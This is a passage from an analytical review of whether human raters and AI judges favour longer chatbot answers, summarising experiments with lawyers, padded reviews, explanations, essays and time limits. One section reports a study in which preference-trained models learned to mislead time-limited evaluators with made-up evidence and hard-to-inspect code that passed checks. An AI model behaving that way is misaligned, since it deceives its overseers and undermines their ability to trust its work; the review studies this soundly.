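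More elaborate procedures did no better in Soumik's experiments. None reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge, and asking for step-by-step reasoning left it unchanged or increased it. Reasoning before the verdict gives a judge more opportunity to notice filler, but also to list everything the longer answer contains.

Skywork's result suggests that training can reduce length bias when instructions don't, and Hou and colleagues offer its training as a possible explanation. But Skywork is only one model, and it differs from the other three in more than its training. Training against length bias can also go too far. Some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested apparently marked answers down for being long, which is just as misleading for someone who needs the longer explanation.

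## What happens when the length of an answer is changed and people judge it again?

Far fewer experiments have changed the length of an answer for human judges than for AI judges. Human judges in most of these experiments consider the longer version better. But something besides length usually changes too, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is length bias.

### Lawyers and a reversed length gap

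In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 30 tasks typical of large American law firms, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three levels of quality. The researchers gave it a list of six qualities, including completeness, precision and depth of analysis, and told it to make all six "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the answers. On some tasks they compared pairs and had to pick a winner, and on others they scored answers one at a time against a checklist written by legal experts.

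In the paired comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time. But the higher-quality answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers could therefore have been choosing based on quality, length or both.

The checklist scores give some reason to suspect that length influenced the lawyers' preferences. By these scores, the higher-quality answer came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones on 14.1% of checklist items, fewer on 10.5% and the same on 75.4%. Yet most items in a sample of the checklists concerned the six qualities, above all completeness. The excellent answers were twice as long but contained little more of what the experts had asked for, and lawyers who saw the answers side by side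 still clearly preferred them. The checklists may instead have left out what made the answers good. Yang and colleagues mention persuasive force and strategic judgment, which experienced lawyers may recognise but find hard to list in advance.

The size of the length gap made no clear difference:

| Difference in length | Higher-quality answer won |
| --- | --- |
| 3 to 337 words | 64.0% |
| 337 to 595 words | 67.1% |
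| 596 to 961 words | 70.7% |
| 962 to 3,171 words | 65.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. The result fits neither explanation of the length association well, since a bigger gap should mean both more useful content and a stronger impression of thoroughness. It also differs from RSI Arena, where the longer answer's share of votes rose with the gap.

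The lawyers worked quickly. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single answer against a checklist took 4.73. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, and in half the comparisons the two answers differed in length by more than that. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had sometimes read it already, but many of them must have skimmed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer may explain some of the speed, but the timing data don't clearly support this. Lawyers who took less than the median time chose the higher-quality answer, which was nearly always the longer one, 64.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who took longer.

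Experience made a bigger difference. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher-quality answer 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years did so only 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or had less use for thorough explanations of things they already knew.

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues reversed the length gap. They kept each excellent answer as it was and had Claude write the weaker one again, with a target length of

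T = 2 × (words in excellent answer) − (words in weaker answer)

If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the target length for the new version of the weaker one would be 1,600 words, making it 400 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 400 words shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, having already judged the original version of each pair.

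| Excellent answer compared with | Pairs | Won when longer | Won when shorter | Drop in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Either | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

After the reversal, the lawyers preferred the answer that Claude had written to a lower standard more than half the time.

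### How much of the drop is length bias?

Yang and colleagues split the excellent answers' original advantage into two parts. L is the part that goes with being longer, and Q is everything else. Reversing the length gap should change the sign of L and leave Q alone:

Win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

Win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 0.703 − 0.437, so L is 13.3 percentage points. Adding them gives 1 + 2Q = 0.703 + 0.437, so Q is 7.0 points. The excellent answers originally won 20.3 points more than an even split, and about two thirds of that lead was associated with length. Under this model, the excellent answers would have won 57% of the time if both answers had been equally long.

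With only 12 lawyers, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q, so length's share of the lead could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

L also doesn't estimate length bias. The equations require the new version of the weaker answer to differ from the old one only in length, but Claude wrote a new answer instead of padding the old one. Claude still had instructions to be concise, avoid filler and include only what each section needed, so it may well have analysed more of the legal issues to reach 1,600 words.

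Suppose the extra analysis makes the new version better by c points. The second equation then becomes

Win rate after = 0.5 + Q − c − L

Leaving out c overestimates L by c/2 and underestimates Q by the same amount. The lawyers' choices fit an L of 13.3 points if c is zero. But they fit equally well if length has no effect of its own, Q is 20.3 points and c is 26.7. In that case, the longer "intermediate" answers would have become more useful than the "excellent" ones, and the lawyers would have been right to prefer them.

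If the length target instead made Claude ramble, c is negative and the true effect of length is larger than 13.3 points. Scoring the new answers against the original checklists would help show which of these happened. Yang and colleagues warn that their split can't separate length bias from real quality, and note that good legal work often has to cover exceptions and fine distinctions, which takes more words.

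### The same answer with a longer explanation

Researchers can control content more tightly by keeping the answer itself the same and changing only how much explanation comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was right. The explanations came in three lengths:

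- Long: the model explained its answer with no instruction about length. The median was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model.
- Short: the model used as few words as possible, with a median of 24 to 34.
- None: the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The median was nine words.

Explanations of each length came in versions worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. This reduced the risk that people would trust longer explanations more just because they sounded more certain.

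Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a difference than no difference, was 25 for long versus short explanations and over 100 for short versus none. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence.

The longer explanations did not appear to help people spot wrong answers, which might have justified the extra confidence. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there was no real difference. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about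 which answers were likely to be wrong that the longer explanations did not convey.

This supports the view that people treat length as a sign of quality. However, the long explanations also gave more reasons than the short ones. The extra reasons didn't help people judge whether the answer was right, but may have taught them something about the subject, which the experiment didn't measure. Most participants also knew too little to check the reasoning, so an expert might have got more from it.

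*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined what people do with such explanations. The 308 participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after seeing a reply from a fictional AI model called Theta. Some replies were a single sentence, and others added a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT. Half the replies each person saw were wrong. The table covers replies without links to sources.

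| Measure | Right reply, one sentence | Right reply, explained | Wrong reply, one sentence | Wrong reply, explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant gave the same answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

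Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout, probably because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. People also thought the explanations for wrong answers were just as good as those for right ones, and were much less likely to want to ask anything further.

Even so, the explanations did more good than harm. They raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. Half the replies were wrong, so the average gain was 3.2 points. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 9.4 points. Explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the chatbot was right less than about 30% of the time. So people who trust fuller answers more may benefit on average, even if they can't tell good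 explanations from bad ones.

A longer answer also gives an attentive reader more chances to find a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation.

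Links helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. Adding three links to a one-sentence reply raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%.

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without an explanation, which is closer to comparing "Yes" with the complete rice answer than to comparing the complete answer with the padded one. Another experiment, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), compared short, medium and long replies. When the reply was right, its length made little difference. When it was wrong, people were most likely to reach the right answer themselves after reading a medium-length reply. They repeated the mistake more often after a short or long one, so a longer reply doesn't always carry a greater risk of misleading people.

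### Essays with the same score

An older way to control for quality, used in research on student essays, is to compare texts of different lengths that experts have given the same score. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) began with English essays that German and Swiss students had written in 30 minutes and trained raters had scored. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding essay length raised this to 62%. The raters may have been biased towards length, or the longer essays may have developed their arguments better in ways that the proficiency measures missed.

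The researchers then chose 45 of the essays so that length and score were unrelated, with five essays for each combination of three scores and three lengths. Eighty-four trainee teachers marked nine essays each, on the same scale the trained raters had used. If the trainees were biased toward length, they should have given the longer essays higher marks.

| Trained raters' score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays |
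| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |

The trainees marked long essays down, especially when the essays were weak. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the trainees may think of writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and longer essays usually contain more mistakes.

But this depends on the trained raters' scores being a fair measure of quality. Suppose the raters give long essays an extra half point for length alone. A long essay with a score of 3 then deserves only 2.5, while a short one with that score deserves all of it. A trainee with no length bias would mark the short essay higher, which is roughly what happened. Fleckenstein and colleagues recognise this problem but think it more plausible that the trained raters were right to value length, at least to a degree. One reason is that writing more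 in a 30-minute test can show fluency in the language. This doesn't apply to chatbots, which can easily produce another 200 words.

The selected essays were also unusual. Of the 1,308 essays available, only 15 were both long and weak, and only 22 were both short and strong. Results from such rare cases may not hold for ordinary essays, let alone for chatbot answers.

### Padding that adds nothing

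The most direct test would be to add text to chatbot answers, check that it contributes nothing useful, and ask people which version is better. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came fairly close to testing this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They used GPT-4o to produce longer and shorter versions of answers to 100 questions from Arena, following the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. Three people compared each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice.

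But the added text sometimes contained new information. One of the paper's examples lengthens a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day and names cortisol as a stress hormone. It also changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification". Someone might prefer the longer version for its details or the shorter one for its plain English, and neither choice would show a length bias.

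Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across these four features and length, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36). The features differ too much for this average to show much about length alone, but it suggests that people favour these features less than reward models do.

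The cleanest padding experiment with human judges used reviews of scientific papers instead of chatbot answers. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, and wrote a padded version of each by hand, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They repeated the review's summary in other sections, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers and copied in the abstract of the paper under review. Each of 458 researchers was then randomly assigned either the original or the padded version of one review to rate. They could consult the paper but didn't know the experiment was about length.

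The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version has a 64% chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half. Padding raised scores by 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and by 0.39 among more senior researchers, who had overseen other reviewers at the conference.

The raters also scored four specific qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised the score for whether the review "covers all the required aspects" by 0.83 points, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 points for understanding, support for claims and constructiveness. People therefore thought a review was more complete when the researchers had only repeated parts of it. This is a problem for any study that measures completeness by asking people how complete an answer seems. Many surveys of chatbot users do this implicitly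 when they ask for an overall rating.

The effect may be smaller with chatbots, for two reasons. People may reward a long review because it suggests that a busy colleague put effort into it, but they have no such reason to reward a long chatbot answer. The raters also saw only one version, and repetition would be easier to notice with the original alongside. This second reason applies to Arena votes, which compare two answers, but not to everyday use, where people usually get only one.

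### How well each design controls content

The experiments differ most in what else could change along with length. The table lists them roughly from the tightest control of content to the loosest.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed besides length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldberg and colleagues | The reviewer's points | Repetition and copied text |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | The question and main points | Specific details and plainness of style |
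| Steyvers and colleagues | The answer and roughly how sure the model sounded | The reasons given |
| Kim and colleagues | The answer | Whether there was any explanation |
| Yang and colleagues | The task, the model and the requested quality | The whole text of the weaker answer |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | The essay question and the trained raters' score | The writer, the argument and the language |

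The most tightly controlled study found a clear length bias in expert readers, which is evidence against the view that people reward length only when it adds content. It also makes a length bias among the lawyers more plausible. The longer answer's 64% chance of scoring higher is 14 points above an even split, close to the 13.3 points associated with length in the legal comparisons. The match is partly luck, because the first figure compares ratings by different people and the second comes from direct choices between two answers. Still, a length bias could be large enough to explain the lawyers' choices even if the rewritten answers were no better. Padding the original weaker answers with repetition, instead of having Claude write new ones, would test whether it does.

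## Do raters with little time rely more on length?

Reading two 800-word answers takes almost seven minutes at 240 words a minute. A rater who chooses between them in one minute can't read both in full and may go by length, which is visible at a glance. If hurried raters rely on length more than unhurried ones do, part of the link between length and ratings comes from hurry, and giving raters more time would weaken it. This hypothesis comes from research on persuasion that predates chatbots by decades.

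### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) describe two ways a message can change someone's mind. People may think through its arguments or respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker, an expert source or the number of arguments. Most cases fall somewhere in between. The theory predicts that people rely relatively more on cues when they are less willing or able to examine the arguments. Willingness depends on things like whether the topic affects them, and ability on things like distraction and prior knowledge. Too little time should reduce ability, as distraction does.

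Petty and Cacioppo had tested the part about willingness in 1984, with 168 university students. According to *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), a Japanese summary of the experiment, each student read a proposal to introduce a graduation exam, supported by three or nine arguments that were strong or weak. Some students learned that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. All the students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

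Among students whom the exam would not affect, nine arguments persuaded more than three, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. Among students who might have to sit the exam, persuasion depended on quality. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones. We would expect a careful rater to treat long answers the same way, rewarding good additions and marking down weak ones.

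Nine arguments contain more content than three, so this study varied content as well as length. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to testing length alone. In that study, 120 students first listed what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it, with two minutes for each list. A week or two later, they read an interview in which a biology graduate student argued against preservation. Every version gave three arguments, each about 160 words in the long versions and about 77 in the short ones. The long arguments had more detail but essentially the same information, and other students had rated the two lengths as similarly strong.

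The table shows the students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, where a higher number means more opposition to preservation. The average beforehand was 2.18.

| Items listed beforehand | Strong arguments, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 4 | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| More than 6 | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

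The longer wording moved the students who knew least by about 1.5 points and those who knew most by about 0.1. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience that strong cases tend to be long, and judge by length when they can't judge the arguments themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the theory predicts a difference between the groups, and that difference could be due to chance (a p-value of about 0.17, or 0.10 in a test for a steady trend). The effect on the least knowledgeable students is statistically significant.

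Rating a chatbot's answer is also different from changing one's mind about the environment, and the students' other ratings are a closer match. Length had no detectable effect on how valid they thought the arguments were, but it made the speaker seem slightly more expert. There was no sign that knowledge protected students from this second effect. Among those who knew most, the longer wording raised the speaker's expertise rating from 10.08 to 11.67 when the arguments were strong and from 6.30 to 9.13 when they were weak. Expert readers likewise gave higher scores to padded peer reviews.

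Other persuasion experiments had mixed results. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people who expected to discuss a topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. For people who expected to discuss something else, the number of arguments made no difference, but the speaker's likability did. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) found no significant overall effect of using nine arguments rather than three. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that more arguments make a speaker seem more expert but also more intent on persuading, which can arouse suspicion.

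Chaiken's result suggests that people who don't examine the arguments may rely on whichever cue is easiest to use. A hurried rater might judge a chatbot's answer by its length, but also by bold text, a confident tone or the first two lines.

### Errors under a three-minute limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on chatbot raters with limited time. The researchers gave small language models preference training on two tasks and had people check the results.

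In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. In both tasks, evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

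Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built from Arena votes and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
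| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The trained reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. After reading one set of made-up figures, an evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to inspect but passed the evaluators' own tests.

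Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator on a task the same time limit, and they don't report how long the answers were. Their experiment therefore can't show whether having less time makes people rely more on length, though it does show that people make many errors under a time limit, and more of them after the model's preference training.

The three-minute limit on the reading task was tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read. In three minutes an evaluator could read less than a fifth of a passage, leaving no time for the model's argument. Evaluators used the full three minutes whether or not the model had received preference training, so they weren't being careless, but most of them couldn't check the argument against the whole text.

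But haste among the people who supply the training data can't explain everything. The judgments of arguments in the second row came from people with no time limit. Training on them still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by 24 points, about as much as training on Arena votes did. So giving raters more time may not be enough to keep a chatbot from learning to make wrong answers convincing.

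### What raters read and what they skip

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out what raters read, so they blurred the text on the screen except around the mouse pointer (*Tracing How Annotators Think*). They recorded 300 people choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. A question and its two answers averaged 356 words in total.

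The raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answers they rejected and 15.6 in those they chose. De Langis and colleagues think that raters often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it.

Stopping early could produce a length bias, because the rater can see that more text follows without knowing what it contains. The padded answer about freezing rice ends by repeating its advice, but someone who stopped before the last sentence wouldn't know that. Stopping early can also make a rater miss useful information. The complete answer ends with the warning about food poisoning, so the same rater would give no credit for it. The recordings don't show which effect is larger, because de Langis and colleagues didn't test whether people who skipped more also favoured longer answers.

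The recordings show why time spent is a poor measure of care. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. Raters who agreed, however, were more likely to return to an answer to reread it. A slow rater may be checking carefully or may just find the choice difficult.

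Comparing quick raters with slow ones is a weak substitute for setting time limits, because people who choose quickly may be skimming, but they may also know the subject well or have an easy pair of answers to compare. Quicker and slower lawyers made similar choices in *JudgmentBench*, but we don't know whether hurrying some of them would have changed their choices.

Recorded times can also include work other than reading. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use these times to measure how strongly raters preferred one answer, on the theory that people decide faster when the choice is clear. They used MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 answer pairs judged by 227 people. They compared times only when they came from the same rater and from texts of similar length, then trained a reward model to treat quicker choices as stronger preferences.

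This made the reward model worse. It scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training that ignored time. Assigning the strengths at random gave 47.7%, so the recorded times were about as informative as random numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were uninformative because MultiPref's raters also had to explain their choices and answer further questions while being timed. Anyone who searched this dataset for a link between haste and length bias would have the same problem.

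People also skim when nobody is hurrying them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 11 people used two chatbots to research their own health questions during hour-long interviews. One was an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to give long answers. The other was a version the researchers had trained to ask about the person's situation. Participants often said they scanned the longer answers for relevant information, whereas people in an earlier round of interviews, who got shorter answers, had more often read everything. Yet when the interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

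The interviews are compatible with two explanations. The raters may have praised text they hadn't read because it looked thorough, or they may have scanned it because that is a sensible way to use a complete answer. Someone with knee pain, for example, may want a list of every likely cause but read only about the two that match their symptoms.

Scanning led some participants to miss the chatbot's clarifying questions. Only one of the ten answered them directly, and some said that they hadn't always noticed them or hadn't realised that they mattered. Participants valued long answers but differed on which chatbot they liked better. Six preferred the one trained to ask questions, three preferred the ordinary one and one had no preference. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive.

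### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would randomly assign time limits to raters and control the content of the answers they rate. Sparks and Areni (2008), in *Style Versus Substance*, offer a partial model. They varied how long people could see a persuasive message, along with its style and the quality of its arguments, but not its length.

For chatbot answers, the experiment would need two kinds of pair:

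- Padding pairs are content-matched and set a complete answer against a padded version of it, like the two longer answers about rice.
- Content pairs set a complete answer against one of the same length in which filler replaces some of the useful content, such as "Yes" followed by 44 words of pleasantries.

Independent readers who know the subject would first have to confirm that the padding adds nothing useful. The two answers in the rice padding pair take about 34 seconds to read, so the time limits might be 10 seconds and two minutes. Longer answers would need longer limits. Raters paid per comparison may not use the extra time, so the researchers could keep the voting button inactive for the first minute for those with the longer limit. They could also blur the text, as de Langis and colleagues did, to record how much people read.

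The explanations predict different win rates for the padded answer:

| Why longer answers win | Padded answer, little time | Padded answer, plenty of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters reward only content they need | About 50% | 50% or less |
| Raters use length when they lack time to read | Above 50% | 50% or less |
| Raters take length as a sign of quality however much time they have | Above 50% | Above 50% |

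A fourth possibility is that hurried raters resent the extra reading and choose the shorter answer. The padded answer would then do worse under the tight time limit than under the generous one.

The content pairs show whether the time limit worked, because all the explanations predict that complete answers will beat filler easily when raters have time to read, and less easily when they don't. These pairs also deal with the problem that hurried raters make more random choices, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and can hide a growing reliance on length.

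Suppose that raters with plenty of time choose the padded answer in 55% of padding pairs and the complete answer in 85% of content pairs. Under pressure, the figures are 55% and 60%. The preference for padding looks unchanged. To compare it with the preference for content, we can convert each win rate p into a weight on the scale that reward models use:

Weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raters gave length a weight of 0.20 under both time limits, but with less time, the weight they gave content fell from 1.73 to 0.41. The weight on length therefore rose from 12% of the weight on content to 49%. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts this kind of relative change. Such a change would make hurried ratings a worse guide to content even if raters liked padding no more than before.

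The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the padded answer won 57% of the time with the generous time limit and 64% with the tight one, researchers would need about 760 independent comparisons under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more comparisons if each person judged many pairs, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

The researchers should also measure what raters already know about each subject, as Wood and colleagues did, because some raters know too little to check an answer however long they have. If these raters favour padded answers under both time limits, while knowledgeable raters do so only when hurried, extra time would help only the knowledgeable raters. The others would need something to check the answer against, such as a reliable source.

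## When do people stop preferring the longer answer?

People must stop preferring longer answers at some point, since someone asking how to freeze rice doesn't want a whole book about it. The point at which they stop is a clue to why they prefer longer answers. If they value completeness, they should stop once an answer contains everything they need, but if they take length as a sign of quality, they could go on preferring longer answers well past that point.

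### Saturation, reversal and difference

Saturation means that extra length no longer raises approval, and reversal means that it lowers approval. In a third pattern, preferences differ between people or tasks, and the average doesn't show that some favor longer answers while others favor shorter ones. The table gives invented win rates for the longer of two answers to the same question.

| Pattern | 100 words against 50 | 200 against 100 | 400 against 200 |
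| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Saturation | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Reversal | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Difference between people | 56% | 56% | 56% |

In the last row, 60% of people choose the longer answer four times out of five, and the other 40% choose the shorter one four times out of five. Everyone has a strong preference, but the average of 56% looks like a mild preference for longer answers that everybody shares.

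Researchers need to compare answers of at least three lengths to the same question to tell whether the preference for longer answers levels off or reverses. Suppose a 100-word answer beats a 50-word one 60% of the time, and a 150-word answer beats the same 50-word one 52% of the time. By the formula that reward models use, the 150-word answer would beat the 100-word one only 42% of the time, so the last 50 words made people like the answer less.

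Finding differences between people requires many choices from each person, which anonymous votes don't provide. Differences between tasks are easier to find because researchers can sort the votes by type of request. Researchers also need to know what the extra words contain. If the second half of an answer is worse than the first, people may mark the answer down for that rather than for its length.

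### A turn at 100 words

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest report of a shift in people's preferences. The study tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language about health, money and local culture. Workers for Karya, an Indian data company, then compared pairs of answers on their phones. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

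People and GPT-4 both slightly preferred longer answers, and people's preference was a little stronger. The preference grew with the gap in length, then weakened when the gap passed 100 words. GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was between 40 and 100 words.

Watts and colleagues suspect that the very long answers contained gibberish, because language models were still poor at many of these languages. If so, evaluators turned against these answers because of their quality, not their length. Other results in the study make this plausible. Open models without extra training in Indian languages came last in every language, and evaluators complained that grammatical errors made answers in Odia and Tamil hard to read. A model that becomes incoherent in a language may also keep writing until it reaches the word limit, which would put a lot of gibberish among the longest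 answers.

The study's data could be used to test this explanation. Evaluators also rated answers one at a time and could tick a box to mark an answer as gibberish. If the explanation is right, people should no longer turn against the longer answer once the marked answers are left out of the comparisons. Adjusting for which model wrote each answer would also help, since weak models may have written most of the long answers in the pairs with the widest gaps in length.

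If GPT-4's preference for longer answers weakened at the same point as people's, the cause is more likely something in the text than the tedium of reading long answers on a phone, which wouldn't affect GPT-4. The researchers describe the weakening without limiting it to people.

Even if the preference for longer answers really does turn at 100 words, that wouldn't settle much about today's chatbots. The researchers limited answers to 300 words, so the study has no evidence on whether people prefer 800 words to 400. The turn also didn't appear in RSI Arena, where the longer answer's share of votes was highest at the widest length gaps, or in *JudgmentBench*, where the lawyers' preference was about the same at every gap.

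### More proposals, lower average marks

A longer answer often has more items, such as ten gift ideas instead of three. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how people judge extra items, though it studied teams' product proposals, not chatbot replies. Each of 148 three-person teams had 40 minutes to design a product and could submit several proposals. Some teams had no AI assistant, and the others had access to one at different stages. Four experts scored every proposal, mostly on seven-point scales, and so did ten language models. A team's score was the average across its proposals.

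Each extra proposal was associated with a score 0.179 points lower from the experts and 0.063 points lower from the AI judges. The difference between these two decreases is 0.116 points (95% interval 0.082 to 0.150).

Averaging alone could produce this result, even if the experts didn't penalize length. If a team has two proposals that score 5 and adds a third that scores 4.46, its average falls by about 0.18 because the third is weaker, even if the experts didn't mind having a third to read. Teams also chose how many proposals to submit, and those that submitted more had less time to spend on each.

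Other ways of scoring lead to different results. Teams that got the assistant only after the first stage, when they were supposed to be choosing among their ideas, submitted 3.63 proposals on average, compared with 2.10 for teams without AI. Their average proposal was not detectably better, but their best proposal scored 0.43 points higher and their total score was 6.31 points higher. A credit of 0.1 points for each proposal submitted was enough to put them clearly ahead on the average score too.

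The same choice arises with a chatbot's list. Someone who needs one gift idea may judge ten suggestions by the best one and skip the rest, while someone who has to read all ten may care more about the average. Adding items can therefore make people like a list more or less depending on how they use it, even if they all agree on how good each item is.

Averaging is less likely to explain the gap between experts and AI judges, because both scored the same proposals. The AI judges may have been worse at spotting the weaker proposals or used a narrower range of scores. The gap is in the same direction as in *PRIMEAPE*, where AI judges favoured the longer answer more than people did when the lengths were far apart.

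### Questions that need only a short answer

If people want completeness, the preference for length should be weakest on questions that a few words can answer. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) built a test called YapBench from 304 prompts that need only a short reply. These are 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 inputs too vague to answer, such as "42" or a row of smileys. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that is correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", and for a vague input it is usually a brief request to clarify.

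Excess length is the number of characters beyond that reply:

Excess = max(0, length of answer − length of shortest sufficient answer)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three categories. Among 76 models, counting some twice because they can run with or without extended reasoning, scores ranged from 23 characters (about four unnecessary words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 (about 240 words, or a minute's reading) for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). A model could also be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5, for example, typically added 8.5 unnecessary characters to a factual answer but 272.5 to its reply to a vague input.

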